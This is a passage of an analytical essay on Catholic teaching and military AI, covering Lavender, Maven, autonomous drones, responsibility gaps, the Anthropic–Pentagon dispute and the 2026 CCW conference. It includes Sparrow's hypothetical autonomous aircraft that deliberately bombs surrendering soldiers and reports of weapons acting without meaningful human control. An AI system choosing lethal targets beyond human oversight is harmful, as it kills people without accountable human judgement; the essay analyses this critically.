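By this standard, Lavender as +972 described it often tracked the wrong thing. One source said it could mark a man because he was using a phone that had once belonged to a Hamas operative. The same man with a different phone would not have been marked. The law of war presumes that a person is a civilian in case of doubt, but neither the software nor a 20-second check applied that presumption.

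But Lavender responded very well to its commanders. When they wanted more targets, they lowered the threshold and got them. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that people must first settle whose reasons are relevant. They argue that if a commander knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack, the weapon meets both conditions, because it does what she wants and she is plainly to blame. So whether Lavender met the tracking condition depends on whether the relevant reasons are the law's or the commanders'.

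Responsibility for the deaths is easier to trace to whoever saw the results of the sample and authorised general use than to the officer at the screen, who did not know why the program had picked a name. The person who authorised it knew that about one name in ten was wrong and could foresee what would follow. If Kahn and colleagues are right that Lavender reflected the confidence level its commanders accepted, the case for holding those commanders responsible is stronger. There would be a gap in responsibility only if the engineers understood the program's limits but left its use to the commanders, while the commanders accepted responsibility but overestimated the program.

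If the reports are accurate, Lavender may have been under meaningful human control in this philosophical sense, exercised by people who accepted thousands of errors. Article 36 wanted a stricter standard, under which the same person understands each attack and decides on it. B. decided on individual attacks without understanding them, while his superiors understood the program's general performance but did not consider individual attacks. No one both understood an attack and decided on it, and the argument from human dignity is also an objection to this. If, as the Israeli military says, an analyst independently examined every target, that analyst could have met Article 36's standard, depending on how thorough the examination was.

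### Speed in Iran and broken links in Ukraine

The United States has used decision-support systems on a large scale in its war with Iran. One of them, the Maven Smart System, combines data from many sensors and helps staff identify targets. Kahn and colleagues, citing a Bloomberg report of March 2026, write that Maven reportedly gave senior commanders information in minutes that used to take hours or days, and that such tools were a key part of how American forces attacked thousands of targets in a short time. Earlier, twenty people in an American army corps used Maven to do roughly the work that had taken a cell of more than two thousand during the invasion of Iraq.

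Many of those two thousand presumably spent their time moving information around, and no judgement is lost without them. Others may have been able to notice that a building had become a school. The reports do not show how long American commanders considered each target. Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) says that reports have linked the use of military AI in Iran to serious harm to civilians, but this does not show that a person with more time would have prevented it. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the American armed forces to incorporate AI and autonomy more fully into military planning, according to Crux's *Holy See renews call for moratorium on AI weapons development* (2026).

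In Ukraine, commanders also use decision-support systems, such as Delta, which gathers battlefield reports. Jamming has given both sides a reason to build drones that can finish an attack after losing their radio link. Typically, the pilot marks a vehicle on the video, and image-recognition software steers the drone over the last few hundred metres. Stop Killer Robots counts Ukraine among the places where armies already deploy autonomous weapons. Whether such a drone qualifies depends on what it does without the link.

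Suppose a pilot watches an ammunition lorry for five minutes, marks it as the target, and loses the link when the drone is 500 metres away. At 100 kilometres an hour, the drone needs another 18 seconds to reach the lorry. If a child cycles up to it in that time, the pilot can't call off the attack, just as a gunner can't recall a shell. A person has still chosen the target, provided the drone can hit only that lorry. But if the drone loses sight of the lorry behind some trees and turns to a similar one, the machine has chosen the new target. An army could prevent this by programming the drone to crash in a field when it loses its target, though some attacks would then fail.

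Before the link broke, this pilot knew more about his target than B. knew about the men he approved as targets. Yet a rule requiring a person to be in contact with the weapon throughout an attack would forbid the drone's last 18 seconds of flight and still allow B.'s 20-second approvals.

### Whether the Vatican's demands cover advice

The ban the Holy See sought does not clearly cover Lavender. The treaty it supported in 2024 was limited to weapons without human control or oversight. The moratorium it wanted in the meantime concerned weapons designed to kill without human decision-making, according to WFIN's *Holy See urges ‘moratorium’ on development of autonomous killing weapons*. With Lavender, an officer approved the target and a pilot dropped the bomb. The definition in the Geneva draft also excludes such a program, because it does not carry out the attack itself.

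The Vatican's reasons for its proposed ban also apply to systems the ban would not cover. In Geneva in August 2024, the Holy See repeated Francis's demand for human control over the choices made by AI programs, and putting a man on a target list is such a choice. The prison software that Francis criticised at the G7 also only made recommendations, and his objection to equating a person with a set of data applies equally to scoring a person from 1 to 100. By 2026 the Holy See was also rejecting nominal supervision, and Leo XIV had taken up the question of who is responsible for a machine's error.

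Governments have partly recognised the problem. A provisional text from the Geneva talks in May 2025, quoted by Kahn and colleagues, asked states to take measures against automation bias, but only for autonomous weapons. A political declaration on military AI, which nearly 60 countries had endorsed by October 2024, asks that everyone who uses military AI or approves its use be trained to guard against automation bias, but it is not a treaty. If the eventual treaty covers only weapons that act without a person, a government could comply by adding an officer who approves each target in 20 seconds.

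## Pope Leo XIV's encyclical of 2026: responsibility, speed and just war

When an officer approves a target in 20 seconds, his superiors can blame him if the target is wrong. Pope Leo XIV, who succeeded Francis in May 2025, criticised the superiors. In *Message of the Holy Father Leo XIV for the 59th World Day* (Leo XIV, 2025), he wrote that political and military leaders increasingly "shirk responsibility" as machines take over decisions about life and death. He put the word "delegated" in inverted commas, presumably because a leader who hands such a decision to a machine is still responsible for it. He called the trend a betrayal of the principles that protect every civilisation, and blamed large private financial interests for pushing states towards it.

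Leo signed that message on 8 December 2025 and returned to the subject in his first encyclical, *Magnifica humanitas*. He signed the encyclical on 15 May 2026, the 135th anniversary of Leo XIII's encyclical on industrial workers, and presented it ten days later. The campaign's main claim now had the authority of an encyclical for the first time.

### The conditions on military AI

The American bishops' conference, the USCCB, published a summary of what Leo taught about war. USCCB's *Magnifica Humanitas and Warfare in the Age of AI* (2026) lists three limits from paragraph 200, to which paragraphs 197 and 198 add two more:

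- A human person must always be accountable, with a clear chain of responsibility.
- Lethal force must stay under "self-aware, responsible human control", and nobody may delegate it to automated processes.
- Countries must build a shared framework that curbs the arms race and protects civilians and infrastructure.
- Nobody may entrust "lethal or otherwise irreversible decisions" to artificial systems.
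- The development and use of AI in war must meet "the most rigorous ethical constraints".

The fourth condition is broader than anything the Holy See had asked for in Geneva. It applies to artificial systems in general, so it could cover a program such as Lavender that only recommends targets. It also covers irreversible decisions that kill nobody, such as opening a dam. Taken literally, it goes too far, because destroying a missile is irreversible and a ship's gun would be forbidden to shoot one down automatically. Francis's rule allowed this because it concerned only the taking of human life. Leo presumably meant decisions that do grave harm to people.

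"Self-aware" in the second condition could mean only that the controller must be a conscious being and not a machine. B., the Israeli officer who used Lavender and felt he was a stamp of approval, met that standard. It could also mean that the controller must be aware of what he is deciding and why, which B. was not. The second reading fits better with a demand for *responsible* control, and it would prevent a military from meeting the condition by adding an officer who approves whatever he sees.

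Leo summed up his demand by saying that AI needs to be "disarmed". Leo XIV (2026), in *Presentation of the Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV*, admitted that the word was strong and said he had chosen it to attract attention. He meant freeing AI from the ways of thinking that make it "an instrument of domination, exclusion and death". His demand covers much more than weapons. He had heard about autonomous weapons that are practically beyond anyone's power to govern, and about algorithms that use prejudiced data to deny people healthcare or work.

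Leo compared disarming AI with nuclear disarmament, which the Church has long supported. The comparison is loose, because nuclear disarmament means dismantling warheads, which inspectors can count, while Leo wants AI to remain in use for the common good, as he says nuclear energy should. Disarming AI is closer to keeping a technology civilian. It is also partly a change of heart. In his December message, Leo had quoted John XXIII's teaching that disarmament fails unless it reaches "people's very souls". A defence ministry could agree with all of this and still keep its autonomous weapons on the ground that they protect the innocent, so any practical restraint has to come mostly from the conditions in paragraphs 198 and 200.

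### Faster, more impersonal and easier to start

Leo gave several reasons for these conditions in paragraph 198, which the USCCB quotes. He wrote that AI "can only bring about conflict more quickly and render it more impersonal". He also wrote that AI lowers the threshold for violence, turns defence into the prediction of threats, and reduces victims to data.

The danger of speed is clearest when both sides automate. Suppose two countries station armed drones along a border and program them to return fire within five seconds. A stray shot could lead to 24 exchanges in two minutes, before either government has found out who fired first. In September 1983, when Soviet satellites falsely signalled incoming American missiles, the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, had a few minutes to assess the alarm and correctly decided it was false. An automatic reply would have left no time for that decision.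 In his December message, Leo quotes John XXIII's 1963 warning that war might start through "some chance and unforeseen circumstance".

But speed doesn't always reduce the time for judgement. If software takes ten minutes to assemble a report that used to take six hours, a commander can use the time saved to think about it. Whether she does depends on her orders and on how fast the enemy is moving. Leo's phrase "can only" rules out this possibility. His claim would have been easier to defend if he had said that AI tends to hasten war where armies compete on speed.

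The claim that AI makes war impersonal relies on another claim in the same paragraph, that any technology for attacking "without seeing the face" of human beings lowers the moral threshold of conflict. A remotely piloted drone, whose crew may watch a man for hours, does fairly well by this test. Artillery does badly, so the test counts against some very old weapons as well as the newest ones. An autonomous drone does even worse than a howitzer, though, if nobody has looked at its target even on a map.

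Leo XIV seems to have had two thresholds in mind: a soldier's reluctance to kill, which distance may weaken, and a government's reluctance to go to war. On the second, *Magnifica Humanitas* (Leo XIV, 2026) repeats the Vatican's earlier warning that autonomous weapons make war more "feasible". Body armour and field hospitals also reduce losses for the side that has them, and nobody wants to ban those. The American bishops anticipate this objection. They call protecting soldiers a laudable goal, but object to technologies that remove human agency completely because these create an illusion that war demands little sacrifice. But war demands less sacrifice from a government when its soldiers are out of danger, and remotely piloted drones achieve that too. Autonomy mainly adds scale, since an army no longer needs a pilot for each drone.

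The remark about predicting threats is more original than the others and deserves more attention. Suppose an intelligence agency uses software to look for signs of an imminent attack. Each year the software examines 1,000 troop movements near the border, two of which are real preparations for an invasion. It detects both, but it also raises a false alarm for 5 per cent of the harmless movements, or about 50 a year. A government that struck first at every alarm would be wrong about 50 times in 52, and each time it could sincerely claim self-defence. In a footnote, Leo quoted Francis's 2020 warning against stretching the right of defence to justify "preventive" attacks. Such software would make those attacks easier to justify, even if people fired every shot.

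### The Pentagon's case for speed

The American government had taken the opposite view of speed four months before the encyclical. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy ordering the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, to become an "AI-first" force (Department of War, 2026). He described military AI as a race for the foreseeable future and concluded that "speed wins".

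Hegseth ordered that the newest commercial AI models reach the armed forces within 30 days of their public release. One project, Swarm Forge, would look for new ways of fighting with AI. Another would develop AI agents for tasks from planning campaigns to "kill chain execution", meaning the steps from finding a target to attacking it. A monthly "Barrier Removal Board" could waive any requirement not set by statute. In principle that might include the 2012 directive on human judgment over the use of force, which is departmental policy, though Hegseth did not mention it.

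He also told the department to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". By alignment he presumably meant how well an AI system does what people intend. He did not estimate either risk, but his reasoning is easy to reconstruct. If an American crew needs ten minutes to check a target and its enemy needs one, the enemy may fire first and kill Americans because their crew was cautious. The pope has no soldiers to lose, so he cannot simply dismiss this argument.

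The weakness of this reasoning is that the enemy can follow it too. If each side gives up nine minutes of checking to keep up with the other, neither gains an advantage and both make more mistakes. Leo asks for a shared framework in his third condition because a country that slows down alone may be worse off. But he does not explain how either side would know that the other had slowed down, which is the verification problem Robert Latiff raised about a treaty.

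The 30-day rule also conflicts with the argument from unpredictability, at least if it applies to targeting software. Suppose testing a new model in realistic conditions takes 90 days. An army that deploys it within 30 days will use it for at least two months before getting the results, and by then a newer model may have replaced it. Hegseth listed "test and evaluation" among the areas where the department should remove obstacles. He did not abandon the laws of war, and he justified the changes by the need for lawful military uses, but his schedule would make it harder for commanders to judge an attack beforehand.

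According to Defense One (2026), the strategy was meant to clear away "responsible AI" and ethical considerations, among other things. Hegseth addressed the subject under the heading "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism", where he banned models with ideological "tuning" and required contracts for AI services to permit "any lawful use".

In February, Monsignor Daniel Pacho restated the Holy See's position at the Conference on Disarmament, a separate negotiating body in Geneva that has been deadlocked for years. Crux presented his speech as a contrast to the Pentagon's new policy, though he did not name the United States in the passages it quoted. He complained that a diplomacy based on force was replacing one that seeks consensus. He said that when autonomous weapons "become" the combatants, the human capacity for moral judgement and "the burden of responsibility" both disappear.

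### Who answers for what nobody foresaw

In December, Leo accused leaders of evading a responsibility that was still theirs, but Pacho said that the responsibility itself disappears. Philosophers call that possibility a responsibility gap. The best-known account of it is *Killer Robots*, a 2007 article by Robert Sparrow, whose later work on respect set off the exchange about enemy combatants.

Sparrow imagined an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs a column of soldiers who have clearly signalled their surrender. Nothing in it has broken. It might have calculated, for instance, that guarding prisoners would cost too much. His argument runs roughly as follows:

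1. An army may kill in war only if somebody can fairly answer for the deaths.
2. The programmers cannot, if they warned the army that the aircraft might choose targets they had not foreseen.
3. The commander cannot, because she neither ordered this attack nor could predict it.
4. The aircraft cannot, because nobody can punish a machine in any way that matters to it.
5. So nobody can answer for the deaths, and the army may not use the aircraft.

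He compared such weapons to child soldiers, who act too independently for their commanders to control them fully but are too young to be blamed.

The usual reply comes from the doctrine of command responsibility. Under the statute of the International Criminal Court, a military commander is guilty of crimes by forces under her effective control if she knew or should have known about them and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. She need not have foreseen the particular crime. Suppose tests show that the aircraft attacks surrendering soldiers on one flight in 500, and she orders 1,000 flights. She can expect about two such attacks, though she cannot say on which flights. If she goes ahead, she is like a man who drives past a school at twice the speed limit without knowing which child he might hit.

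This reply defeats the third step in most realistic cases, though it needs some changes to the law. Command responsibility presupposes that a subordinate has committed a crime, and a machine cannot commit one. So a prosecutor would have to charge the commander with the crime itself, and many war crimes require intent. It's uncertain whether knowingly accepting a risk would meet that requirement. States could settle this by creating a new offence of recklessly using an autonomous weapon.

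A gap remains when everybody was careful. If the army tested the aircraft thoroughly and it then did something nobody had reason to expect, punishing the commander would be unfair. But the same is true when an ordinary missile loses a fin and hits a house. People call that an accident, the state may compensate the family, and nobody concludes that armies may never fire missiles. Sparrow's first premise is therefore too demanding if it requires a guilty person for every death. He could answer that the aircraft selected its victims, so their deaths were no accident. That may be a reason to object to the aircraft, but it repeats the objection from dignity and does not show that somebody must be to blame.

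Leo's complaint about leaders is easier to defend than Sparrow's argument because it does not require proof that nobody is responsible. The remedy is also simpler, since a clear chain of responsibility puts somebody in charge at every stage before anything goes wrong. For Sparrow's aircraft, the designers would answer for the training data and for disclosing known faults, the testers and buyers for their decision to trust it, the commander for where and when she sent it, and ministers for the policy. People who accept these roles know what they will have to answer for, which makes it much fairer to hold them to it afterwards.

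In a long chain of responsibility, ten people may each make a defensible decision and each blame the next, so someone near the top must answer for the whole. The blame may also fall on the most junior person within reach, whom the American researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a moral crumple zone, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. The USCCB speaks of accountability to a human person but does not say which person has the final responsibility. A fair chain would also have to give each person the power to refuse or stop, since nobody can properly answer for what she could not prevent.

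### Anthropic's refusal

In early 2026 a dispute began over whether an AI company should have that power. Anthropic, the American maker of the Claude models, had agreed to let the Pentagon use them for all lawful purposes except lethal autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans, but the government wanted no exceptions. In February President Donald Trump and Hegseth accused the company of endangering national security and designated it a supply chain risk, as ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reported. Anthropic sued on 9 March.

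Anthropic objected to autonomous weapons because of the present state of the technology. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that "frontier AI systems are simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons". In court the company argued that the government was punishing it for its opinions and misusing a national security law to blacklist it.

The Pentagon feared that Claude would refuse to do something the armed forces needed. This is a reasonable worry, since a program that stops working in the middle of an operation can get soldiers killed. The government can also argue that commanders answer to the law and to an elected president, while a company answers mainly to its owners. On this view, a contract that allows any lawful use leaves the decision with the people who will be held responsible for it.

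In Anthropic's favour, the maker of a system often knows its faults best, and a government that dislikes a supplier's terms can buy from another. The word "lawful" also excludes little, because no binding international rule yet deals specifically with autonomous weapons. If the chain of responsibility begins with design, designers need some freedom to say what their product is unfit for. But they could often do this by refusing to sell, rather than by building restrictions into a product that the army already relies on. The strength of Anthropic's position therefore depends partly on whether the Pentagon knew about the restrictions when it bought the product. The dissenting judge in the case stressed that the company had been open about them.

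On 25 September 2026 a federal appeals court in Washington upheld, by two votes to one, the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. According to ETV Bharat, the majority found "ample support" for the designation because Anthropic admits that it builds restrictions into Claude and the department could reasonably fear further ones. The judges saw no reason to doubt the company's noble intentions but held that the definition of a supply chain risk depends on what a company does, whatever its motives. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She found that a supplier who openly enforces its own limits does not pose the kind of danger the statute covers, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

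Judge Rita Lin had ruled the other way in a parallel case in California that summer. She found that the government had wanted to make a public example of Anthropic for its "arrogance" and had no real basis for thinking the company would sabotage its model. The two rulings concern different legal rules, and both stand for now. The Pentagon may stop its contractors from using Claude in their work for the department, but the appeals ruling does not bar Claude from the rest of the federal government. Anthropic said it was considering further review. Neither court had to decide whether autonomous weapons are lawful or whether using them is wrong.

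Fourteen Catholic scholars did address the moral question, telling the courts in March that Anthropic had acted as "a responsible and moral corporate citizen", according to OSV News' *Catholic moral theologians, ethicists back Anthropic in government AI showdown*. They wrote in their brief to the appeals court that they spoke for themselves and not for the Church, and that many of them disagreed with Anthropic about the direction of AI development (Catholic Moral Theologians and Ethicists, 2026). Four of the scholars, including Charles Camosy of the Catholic University of America, wrote the main argument.

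The scholars called their position "more strident" than Anthropic's. Anthropic objects to weapons that are unreliable, so it could drop its objection once they improve. The scholars oppose lethal autonomous weapons in principle, even perfectly reliable ones. They agreed with Anthropic only that existing systems are too unreliable for autonomous targeting, and drew a contrast with Waymo, which says its self-driving cars must be demonstrably safe.

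Leo has not taken Anthropic's side in the lawsuit. At the presentation of the encyclical in May, he thanked a "Mr Olah", presumably Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah, for accepting an invitation to speak with the Church. The invitation shows that the Vatican was willing to talk to an AI company during its dispute with Washington, but sharing a platform with the company is weak evidence of support for its case.

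### Is just war theory outdated?

The scholars' main argument came from just war theory, the tradition from Augustine and Aquinas that sets out when a war is justified and how armies may fight it. Two months later, in paragraph 192 of the encyclical, Leo XIV wrote that this theory "is now outdated", though he made an exception for "the right to self-defense in the strictest sense". He argued that people have too often used the theory to justify any kind of war, and that humanity has better tools, such as dialogue, diplomacy and forgiveness. The American bishops' summary quotes his sentence about those tools but omits the one before it, which calls the theory outdated.

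Leo allowed self-defence, so he cannot have meant that every war is wrong. In his footnote he quoted a passage from Francis that refers to the Catechism, the Church's official summary of its teaching, which allows military defence under "rigorous conditions". The aggressor must be doing lasting, grave and certain damage, other means must have failed, success must be a serious prospect, and the fighting must not cause worse evils than it removes. The Catechism describes these as the traditional elements of just war doctrine. Five paragraphs later in the encyclical, Leo objected that autonomous weapons violate another principle of just war theory, that armed force should be a last resort.

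Leo therefore seems to have rejected the wider permissions people have drawn from just war theory while keeping most of its tests. Medieval and early modern writers allowed a ruler to go to war to punish a wrong or recover stolen land, and some modern ones defend preventive war. The passage from Francis warns against such broad interpretations. Leo's reasons also concern how people have used the theory and what alternatives exist now. On that reading, his sentence is partly a judgement about present circumstances, which binds Catholics less firmly than a moral principle does.

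Catholics had been arguing about just war theory for years. In April 2016 participants at a conference in Rome, organised by Pax Christi and a Vatican department, asked the Church to stop using or teaching it and to develop an ethic of nonviolence and just peace instead. They argued that as long as the theory is available, governments and churches will use it before seriously trying anything else. Francis came close to this view in 2020, when he wrote that it is very difficult nowadays to invoke the old criteria for a just war.

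The theologians Mark Allman and Tobias Winright replied to the conference that the just war tradition is still indispensable for protecting people under attack, and that it can be combined with work for peace. The American writer George Weigel had earlier defended the theory more aggressively. He argued that it starts from a government's duty to protect justice and order, not from a presumption against war. He also used it to support the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which John Paul II opposed. Leo could cite this as an example of his complaint. Defenders of the theory can answer that Weigel misapplied it, and that this does not make it outdated, just as a wrong verdict does not make the criminal law outdated.

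Leo's wording is harder to apply when a government massacres its own citizens and a neighbouring country has the means to stop it, because the neighbour would not be defending itself in the strictest sense. John Paul II taught in 2000 that when civilians face an unjust aggressor and peaceful efforts have failed, it is legitimate and even obligatory to take measures to disarm him. Unless Leo's exception covers the defence of others, he has departed from that teaching and given up the most important use of just war theory.

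Leo's complaint concerned excuses for going to war and does not settle the status of the rules for fighting one. Distinction and proportionality in attack apply to both sides however the war began, so even a soldier defending his country in the strictest sense may not shoot a civilian. Treaties also bind states to both rules, and the Catechism says that the moral law remains valid during armed conflict.

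The Catholic Moral Theologians and Ethicists relied on these rules to argue that, for any violent act in war, a human being must make particular judgements about whether the force is proportionate and whether it will spare non-combatants. They said such judgements are prudential and involve more than matching patterns, so no lethal autonomous weapon could ever meet the conditions of a just war. The argument depends on what counts as a particular judgement. A commander who sends a radar-hunting drone over empty sea has judged a particular attack in advance, and the scholars did not explain why that is insufficient. Their argument is stronger against weapons that lack any meaningful human oversight, which is how they described the systems that Anthropic refused to support.

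The scholars also argued, on grounds outside just war theory, that autonomous weapons obscure who acted, speed up decisions until people may no longer take part in them, and bypass practical judgement. They ranked these reasons below the argument from the rules of war. Leo gave this kind of reason more prominence, basing his prohibition in paragraph 198 on the claim that moral judgement involves conscience, personal responsibility and recognising the other as a person, none of which can be reduced to calculation.

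He could thus make his case without naming just war theory, but hardly without its rules. Anyone who says that a human being must control lethal force accepts that some killing in war is permissible, and the person in control needs a standard for telling which. An officer cannot work out from conscience alone how many civilians he may endanger to destroy an ammunition lorry. A strict pacifist would avoid the question by forbidding both the officer and the machine to attack, but then he could not object to the machine on the ground that it replaces the officer's judgement.

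The rules can also restrain a country whose cause is just. An invaded country fighting strictly in self-defence might be able to hold a town only with drones that choose their own targets after the enemy has jammed their radio links. Leo's exception permits the country to fight, but paragraph 198 forbids it to leave those lethal decisions to the drones. Its government would have to risk the town and its people to obey the prohibition.

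## The November 2026 treaty conference and the Holy See's position paper

Leo XIV can forbid Catholics to leave lethal decisions to drones, but most armies will change their weapons only if their governments agree on a law. The parties to the CCW had a chance to start writing one at their Seventh Review Conference, which opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026. The GGE's mandate was about to expire, and governments had to decide what to do with the text the group had adopted in September.

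More senior Vatican figures than usual argued for limits that autumn. Cardinal Pietro Parolin, the Vatican's secretary of state and the pope's most senior deputy, addressed the United Nations in September. He called for accountability in the use of lethal autonomous weapons and said that control of such powerful tools "must not remain in the hands of a select few", according to IBTimes UK's *Pope Leo's Warning About AI Weapons Reveals a Wider Divide* (2026). Leo went much further on 30 October, when he asked the states about to meet in Geneva to take concrete steps to prohibit these weapons, as El Diario de Sonora's *El papa León XIV insta a prohibir las armas autónomas letales* (2026) reported.

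In Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), three campaign groups asked the conference for a one-year mandate to negotiate a new protocol. Stop Killer Robots (2026) had already counted more than 70 states that were ready to negotiate from the GGE's text. Of these, 66 were parties to the CCW, just over half of its 128 members.

### The Holy See's demands

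The Holy See set out its own demands in a working paper (CCW/CONF.VII/WP.10) dated 19 November. It asked for a legally binding agreement and, until governments concluded one, a moratorium on developing and using LAWS. Catholic Culture's *Holy See articulates position on lethal autonomous weapons systems* quotes the paper's central sentence, which also calls for a specific prohibition on weapons that target human beings or "whose use can be expected to cause accidental human casualties". InfoVaticana's *La Santa Sede pide en Ginebra prohibir las armas autónomas* (2026) takes this to mean that a treaty would ban these two kinds of weapon and regulate the rest.

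On that reading, the Holy See was asking for a narrower permanent ban than before. Archbishop Jurkovič had wanted to prohibit all LAWS in 2016, and Francis had wanted to ban their use. Under the new proposal, a ship's gun that shoots down missiles or a drone that hunts other drones could remain legal. The narrower ban better fits the Holy See's best argument, that a machine wrongs the people it targets by failing to consider them as persons, because that argument does not apply when the target is a missile.

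The clause on casualties is much stricter than the law of war, which allows a commander to attack an ammunition depot even if she expects to kill two civilians nearby, as long as the attack is proportionate. The Holy See's rule would forbid her to send an autonomous weapon if she expected even one accidental death. She could still send a piloted aircraft. If the aircraft would kill the same two civilians, the rule saves nobody, and if the aircraft is less accurate, the rule may lead to more deaths. The Holy See can defend this result only by arguing that it matters who judged the attack, as well as how many people died.

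The wording also leaves two cases unclear. A drone that attacks a tank will probably kill the crew, and those deaths are hardly accidental, even though the drone was searching for a tank and not for people. A patrol flight over the sea may have only a one in 200 chance of killing a fisherman, so nobody would expect a death on any one flight, but the navy should expect two deaths over 400 flights. A treaty would have to specify whether the rule applies to each flight or to the whole campaign.

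The Holy See also revived its 2021 proposal for an International Organization for Artificial Intelligence. According to Vatican News, it suggested that states study the idea of a body to oversee the peaceful use of AI, modelled on the institutions that oversee activities in outer space. The main one is the UN Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space, which helped produce the 1967 treaty that bans nuclear weapons in orbit. The committee works by consensus and has no inspectors, and the UN's register of satellites relies on what governments report. Governments have some reason to report honestly because other countries can track a satellite with radar and telescopes. Other countries can't check a drone's software by watching it, so an AI body built on this model would depend heavily on its members' honesty.

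### A real chance to refuse

Payne, in *Vatican To UN Weapons Conference*, quotes the Holy See's demand that decisions over life and death remain under "effective, self-aware and responsible human control". The phrase comes from Leo's encyclical, where it was open to a weak reading. In the working paper, the Holy See gave it more content. Vatican News reports these conditions:

- Whoever authorises an attack must take account of the context, the system's limits and the foreseeable consequences.
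- Screens and procedures must give that person a real opportunity to question a recommendation and refuse to use force.
- The controls must still work when communications deteriorate.
- The people who design, train, authorise and use the system must answer for it, and documented roles, system records and operational logs must support this.

The Holy See added that when the pace of operations makes intervention impossible, nominal supervision is not real control. B., the Israeli officer who said he spent about 20 seconds on each of Lavender's targets, would fail the first condition because he did not know why the program had picked a name. He could formally have refused, but he was not given the time or evidence to find a reason to. A weapon that picks its own target makes no recommendation, so the Holy See's use of the word "recommendation" extends its conditions to decision-support systems,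 which its proposed ban does not clearly cover.

Good records would make it much easier to detect supervision in name only. A log with the time of each recommendation and approval could have settled the dispute over how quickly officers approved targets in Gaza, and would also show how often they refused. If one recommendation in ten is wrong and a reviewer catches half of the mistakes, she will refuse about five recommendations in a hundred and approve a hundred in a row only about 0.6 per cent of the time. An investigator who found long unbroken runs of approvals would have good grounds to think that nobody was properly reviewing the recommendations. But an army can keep such logs secret, so they deter careless approvals only if a court or another independent body may read them.

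The condition about communications is harder to interpret. If an enemy jams the radio link, nobody can send an order to stop. The controls that still work are those somebody set before launch, such as a boundary on the map, a time limit, or an instruction to crash in a field. An army can test these by jamming its own drone on a range, which makes the condition unusually practical. But if such limits count as control, the Holy See has accepted that a person may make some of the judgments in advance. Its earlier texts left little room for this. Governments mean this kind of advance judgment when they say that a commander can control an autonomous weapon through the limits she sets.

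### Why obeying the law of war is not enough

According to Vatican News, the Holy See says in its paper that compliance with international humanitarian law is necessary but not sufficient for autonomous weapons, because it leaves open the prior question of whether anyone may legitimately delegate lethal force.

The law of war already contains a rule of this kind, the ban on recruiting child soldiers. A commander who recruits a fourteen-year-old breaks the law even if the child fires only at enemy combatants and spares everyone who surrenders. The comparison is imperfect, because the ban mainly protects the children and a drone needs no protection. But it shows that lawyers can treat who may kill as a separate question from how well they do it.

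However, governments wrote the rule on child soldiers into treaties and have written no such rule about machines. Without one, the Holy See appeals to the public conscience under the Martens clause, and votes at the United Nations give this appeal some support. Главком's *«Машини*, a Ukrainian news report, records that the General Assembly adopted resolutions on autonomous weapons by 166 votes to 3 in December 2024 and by 164 to 6 a year later. These votes are better evidence than attendance at a conference on the subject. Still, a government can vote for more work on a weapon without believing the weapon is already unlawful.

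The Holy See also argued that applying IHL requires human beings, because proportionality and the rule against unnecessary suffering call for interpretation, good faith and prudent judgement, which it described as irreplaceable human virtues. If this is right, no machine can apply the law properly, and a court might forbid many autonomous weapons without considering the prior question. That question becomes important if machines can one day match the results of good human judgement. The Holy See could then no longer cite machines' mistakes in defence of its ban, and for that case the summaries of its paper give only the reason Leo had already given in the encyclical.

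### What the GGE adopted, and what it cut

The text before the conference contained very little of this. Robert in den Bosch, the GGE's chair, called it a monumental result when he presented it to the preparatory committee in September, according to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The group had agreed on a description of LAWS, on the need for control and human judgement to ensure that their use complies with the law, and on measures to reduce risks and keep people accountable. Italy's delegate noted that the text allows people to exercise this judgement and control "directly or indirectly". A government could argue that a commander who sets a drone's search area in the morning is controlling it indirectly that afternoon.

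Austria complained that a few delegations had made fundamental changes at the last minute and that the group had deleted important paragraphs. Brazil regretted the loss of requirements that the weapons be reliable and predictable and that their use be traceable. It also said that the final text did not recognise the existing ban on weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate or limit. France listed other omissions, including limits on a system's ability to change its own mission parameters, which the December 2025 draft had included. Panama and Cuba regretted the removal of ethical considerations.

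The ICRC had tried to prevent some of these cuts. Its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), published in August, called the draft a sufficient basis for negotiations but proposed two additions. One would have restricted LAWS to military objectives by nature, such as tanks, warships and missiles. A bus may become a lawful target while it carries soldiers, but it may be taking children to school by the time the weapon finds it. Tanks are much less likely to change to civilian use in that time.

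The other addition would have banned LAWS that people trigger by their "presence, proximity or contact", or whose target profile represents people. The quoted words closely follow the Ottawa treaty's definition of an anti-personnel mine. The ICRC found it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such weapons would not pose a significant risk to civilians and to wounded or surrendering soldiers. It also warned that police forces and armed groups could acquire them. The ICRC's argument does not depend on any view of dignity or the human mind, so it may persuade governments that the Holy See cannot.

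| | Holy See, November 2026 | GGE elements, September 2026 | ICRC, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons that target people | Ban | No specific ban | Ban |
| Accidental harm | Ban if users can expect human casualties | Existing IHL applies | Ban if users cannot anticipate and limit the effects as IHL requires |
| Human control | Real opportunity to refuse; controls that survive jamming | Control and human judgement, direct or indirect | Detailed measures; predictable and reliable weapons |
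| Records | Documented roles, system records and logs | Accountability measures, but no traceability requirement | Traceable operation |
| Legal form | Binding treaty, with a moratorium until then | Left open | Binding treaty, with negotiations in 2027 |

### The case against new rules

Russia's delegate said at the September meeting that IHL fully applies to weapons that use AI and that he saw no convincing argument for further preventive restrictions or bans. He accepted that people must control such weapons but wanted each state to decide how. The United States holds that existing law is sufficient, but its delegate was more accommodating in tone, praising the GGE's text and asking for more work on how existing rules apply, with voluntary exchanges in which states would describe their own practice.

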